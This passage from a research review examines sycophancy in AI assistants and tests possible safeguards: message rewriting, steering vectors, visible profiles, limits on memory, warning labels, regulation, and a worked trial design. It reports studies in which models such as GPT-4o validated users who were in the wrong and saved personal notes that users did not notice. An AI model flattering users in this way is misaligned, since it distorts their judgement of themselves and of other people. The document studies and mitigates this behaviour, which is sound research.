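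The experiments used single artificial messages and no human participants. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could make an assistant seem less caring, encourage evasive answers or subtly change the user's meaning.

### Changing what the model assumes

A model may reassure people because it assumes they want reassurance. When Cheng and colleagues asked models to describe the person behind a message, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in descriptions of people asking about personal conflicts and decisions. They also examined eight long transcripts from six people who had suffered delusional spirals. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores to assumptions linked to sycophancy, such as that the user wanted emotional support.

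These assumptions often don't match what people expect from AI. Cheng and colleagues showed two groups of crowdworkers messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. The first group thought of the messages as addressed to a person, and in 94% of answers they said the sender wanted comfort or validation. The second group imagined sending the messages to an AI, and in only 58% of answers did they say they would expect comfort or validation. Part of this gap may come from the wording of the questions, because the first group judged what the sender wanted and the second judged what they themselves would expect.

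To change an assumption, the researchers trained a probe, a set of weights that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly it holds that assumption. They then used these weights as a steering vector, much as Kirk and colleagues did to control warmth. Weakening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made two Llama models less validating. It lowered an automatic measure of reply quality by at most about 10%, whereas steering directly against sycophancy lowered it by half or more in some cases. But steering had weak and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models that assumed more strongly that the user wanted objectivity also gave vaguer answers.

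An assistant could instead tell users what it is assuming, for example "I'm treating this as a request for reassurance", and let them correct it. Cheng and colleagues propose testing how people respond to this. One reason for caution is that having models list their assumptions before answering sometimes made their replies more sycophantic.

### Profiles that users can see and correct

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, which shows what an open model has inferred about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can change an inference and see how the reply changes. In a test with 19 people, mostly students and researchers, the inferences about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns.

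The controls let users see effects they would otherwise have missed. One man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had inferred their details. An accurate profile might therefore make people more willing to believe the assistant's other claims about them, including false ones.

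Such controls only help people who use them. *Ghost of the past* (2024) found that 28 of 40 users didn't know that ChatGPT was using memories, and 30 hadn't noticed the notification when it saved one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* points out that OpenAI told users on its help page in early 2026 that they were "in control of what ChatGPT remembers", although ChatGPT saves nearly all its notes unprompted.

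Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to seeing what an LLM infers about them in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* They built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest (1.7) for the 23 inferences that people found both surprising and intrusive.

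Participants objected to some accurate inferences as well as inaccurate ones. Of the 215 inferences, 22 were inaccurate and made participants uncomfortable, often because the tool had treated a task as a fact about the person. For example, it inferred that one participant was interested in acting from a brainstorming session for a course. Another 15 were accurate, but participants did not want to see them. Participants wanted to correct the inaccurate inferences and restrict the use of the unwelcome accurate ones. They were also less comfortable with ChatGPT using inferences about their relationships (3.1) than about their interests (4.2).

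These ratings indicate what users will tolerate, but a user may be comfortable with a description that is changing how they see themselves.

### Whether a visible profile acts as a label

Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants used the tool to learn about themselves. One called it "a lens or a prism back into my own life", and another said it helped them know themselves better. Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but nobody saw another person's profile for comparison, so the Barnum effect could explain some of this. In the TalkTuner study, one man worried about a wrong profile that "reinforces" an existing insecurity.

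A profile page could therefore act as a label, and how it presents its contents probably matters. An entry like "Asked for help softening two emails in March" records what a person did and lets them judge whether it means anything, while "Avoids conflict" describes what they are like. Links to the original messages would also help people notice when a broad claim has little evidence behind it.

Swann and Hill found that people mostly kept their self-view if they could dispute a false description of themselves, so a summary that users can read but not edit may be riskier than one they can correct.

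No published experiment appears to have tested whether the way an assistant shows users their profiles changes how they see themselves. A company could randomly assign users to see broad traits, dated events, or nothing from their profiles, with or without an edit button. A month later, it would ask all of them to rate themselves on the traits in their profiles, including traits they hadn't been shown. If self-ratings moved towards the profile only among users who saw broad traits, the company should show events instead.

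### Storing less

A company could let an assistant store notes about a user's plans and preferences but not about their personality, motives or relationships. The assistant would then have fewer stored psychological inferences to repeat, which would weaken the loop in which a note shapes replies that then seem to confirm it. The restriction would also exclude some useful notes, such as one recording that a user finds long explanations stressful. The assistant could still make the same inferences within a single conversation.

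Expiry dates suit statements that are true only for a while. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted inferences from a single task to disappear afterwards, and one complained that something she mentioned once became "a large core memory". With an expiry date, a note such as "I'm hopeless with money" might lapse after a month unless the user said it again. The assistant shouldn't count its own later questions about money as fresh evidence, or those questions would renew the note.

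Memory-free conversations are the simplest safeguard, but their benefit is uncertain. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made some 2025 models much more likely to side with users who were in the wrong. That is a good reason to leave memory out of advice about quarrels. But trials lasting five days and four weeks found little effect of memory on users' self-efficacy or social health. An assistant without memory also can't point out that a user described the same friend differently last week.

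Dash and colleagues propose a tool that acts before a message reaches the assistant. It predicts what ChatGPT would save from the message, warns about sensitive details and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The best version predicted ChatGPT's real notes fairly closely, with an average similarity of 0.70 on a measure where 1 means identical meaning.

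Dash and colleagues designed the tool for privacy, but much like the method that Dubois and colleagues tested, it turns a first-person statement into a question. It might therefore also reduce sycophancy, though neither team tested the combination. The drawback is that the assistant no longer has the information that the user wants to quit.

### Warnings

Users rarely notice sycophancy as it happens, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). Warnings might be expected to fix this, but they place the burden on users.

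The first tests involved writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people, that found the same kind of shift. In the second, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. The suggestions also had more influence when they came through the writing assistant than when they were shown as plain text, possibly because people worked them into their own writing, which a warning does not prevent.

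Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings in conversations about real conflicts. Their 2,610 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. The banner above the chat had four versions. One was blank, one identified the chatbot as an AI, one warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added to that warning that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

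The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations) and made them less inclined to use it again. Neither warning significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People also felt just as understood, which may be why the chatbot's influence persisted.

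This is good evidence that warnings don't help much, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. Before collecting data, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and planned to conclude that a label had failed if the confidence interval excluded an improvement that large. On the measure of how much participants felt they were in the right, the two sycophancy warnings had estimated benefits of 0.08 and 0.09, but the intervals reached 0.19 and 0.20, so those results are inconclusive by the researchers' rule. On willingness to repair, only the strongest warning failed by that rule, with a benefit of at most 0.09.

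Some evidence supports warnings. They protected many of the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' study, but those users reasoned perfectly. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false news, but such a label identifies a particular false claim. A general warning such as "It may agree with you even when you are wrong" leaves users to work out which replies to doubt. A more informative warning might give the assistant's record, such as "this assistant sided with 85 of 100 people who were in the wrong", but nobody appears to have tested one.

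Even users who know how an AI is misrepresenting them may accept it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote about politics with and without AI help. Readers thought the writers who had used AI were more opinionated and more competent. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them.

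### Breaks and a choice of style

Reminders to take a break are popular with lawmakers, but no published study seems to have tested whether they change users' beliefs. A pop-up dismissed in seconds is a far weaker intervention than the two weeks without AI that Zhao and colleagues tested.

Letting users choose a more critical assistant would help those who want one, but most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison chose the affirming version. Users may also not know what they are choosing. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025), people who designed their own chatbots misjudged how the chatbots would behave on 11 of 15 traits. Someone who asks for a "supportive" assistant may not expect it to take their side in every quarrel. A preview would help users make a more informed choice if it showed how each style responds to someone who is clearly in the wrong.

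### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning harmful influence itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances.

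The Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, so a slow effect can count. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add that a system can break the ban even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example if it learned in training to exploit human feedback. But a user who gradually comes to see his friends as less patient may not make any particular decision as a result. It would also be hard to argue that a small fall in satisfaction with other people is a significant harm to any one user.

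The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring measurement. It gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which covers changes to beliefs as well as behaviour. However, the Code defines harmful manipulation as strategic distortion aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, which doesn't obviously include an unplanned change in how users see themselves.

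California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts. During continuous use, operators must remind users they know are minors at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year on how often they refer users to crisis services.

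These duties do little about drift. Someone who talks to an assistant for ten minutes a day spends about 60 hours with it in a year without triggering a three-hour reminder. The notice that users are talking to an AI resembles the banner that had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

China's internet regulator proposed broader rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction. The draft would prohibit providers from designing services to replace users' social relationships or control their psychology. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, step in when they detect extreme emotions or addiction, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. They would therefore be monitoring effects on users as well as the content of replies. But monitoring dependence could miss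 changes in belief, because a user who relies very little on an assistant could still adopt its description of their sister.

None of these rules requires a company to measure whether its assistant changes what users believe about themselves or other people.

### A worked test of one safeguard

A company might want to know whether turning statements into questions would protect users' satisfaction with the people around them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks, this satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations lower with an affirming assistant than with a neutral one.

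The company recruits new users who consent to an experiment and randomly assigns them to two groups. In one, a second model turns each statement about other people into a question before the assistant answers. In the comparison group, the second model rewords each statement but leaves it as a statement, so both groups face the same delay and the same risk of garbled messages. Everyone rates their satisfaction before the trial, weekly for four weeks and again a month later, and the company names the four-week score as the main outcome.

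An ordinary assistant is probably less affirming than the experimental one, so the safeguard could recover only part of the 0.20. The company decides beforehand that 0.10 is the smallest improvement worth having. If first and last scores correlate at 0.7, detecting that improvement with 80% power takes about 800 people per group, or 1,000 recruited per group if a fifth drop out. The 95% confidence interval will then extend about 0.07 on either side of the estimate.

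| Estimated improvement | Confidence interval | Decision fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | Adopt, because the interval excludes zero |
| 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Recruit a fresh sample, because the result is inconclusive |
| 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.08 | Reject, because the interval excludes 0.10 |

The company also has to check that the assistant hasn't simply become disagreeable. Researchers write 2,000 conflicts and specify what really happened in each, with the user in the right in half and in the wrong in the rest. The assistant sees only the user's account. The table shows an assistant like the one in the earlier example of ten agreements, and two ways a safeguard might change it.

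| Version | Agrees with users in the right | Agrees with users in the wrong | Agreement multiplies the odds of being right by | Objection divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Better judgement | 93% | 45% | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Needless disagreement | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Both changed versions disagree with users more, but only the first gives them better information. The version in the last row objects so often to users who are right that its objections are weaker evidence of a mistake than they were before. The company could therefore require the assistant to object in fewer than 10% of the conflicts where the user is right. If it objected in 70 of those 1,000 conflicts, the confidence interval would run from about 5.4% to 8.6%, and the safeguard would pass.

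Other side effects can be found only by studying users. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that ratings of respect and satisfaction with the assistant will fall, so the company should decide in advance how large a fall it will accept. It should also keep surveying people who switch to a more flattering rival assistant, since the safeguard no longer protects them. Researchers should check separately whether the assistant still comforts users who are grieving or frightened and want comfort rather than an assessment.

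If a safeguard improves the assistant's judgement but not users' satisfaction with other people, it has changed the model without addressing what makes users dissatisfied. It then becomes more likely that they are dissatisfied because they compare other people with an assistant that is always attentive.
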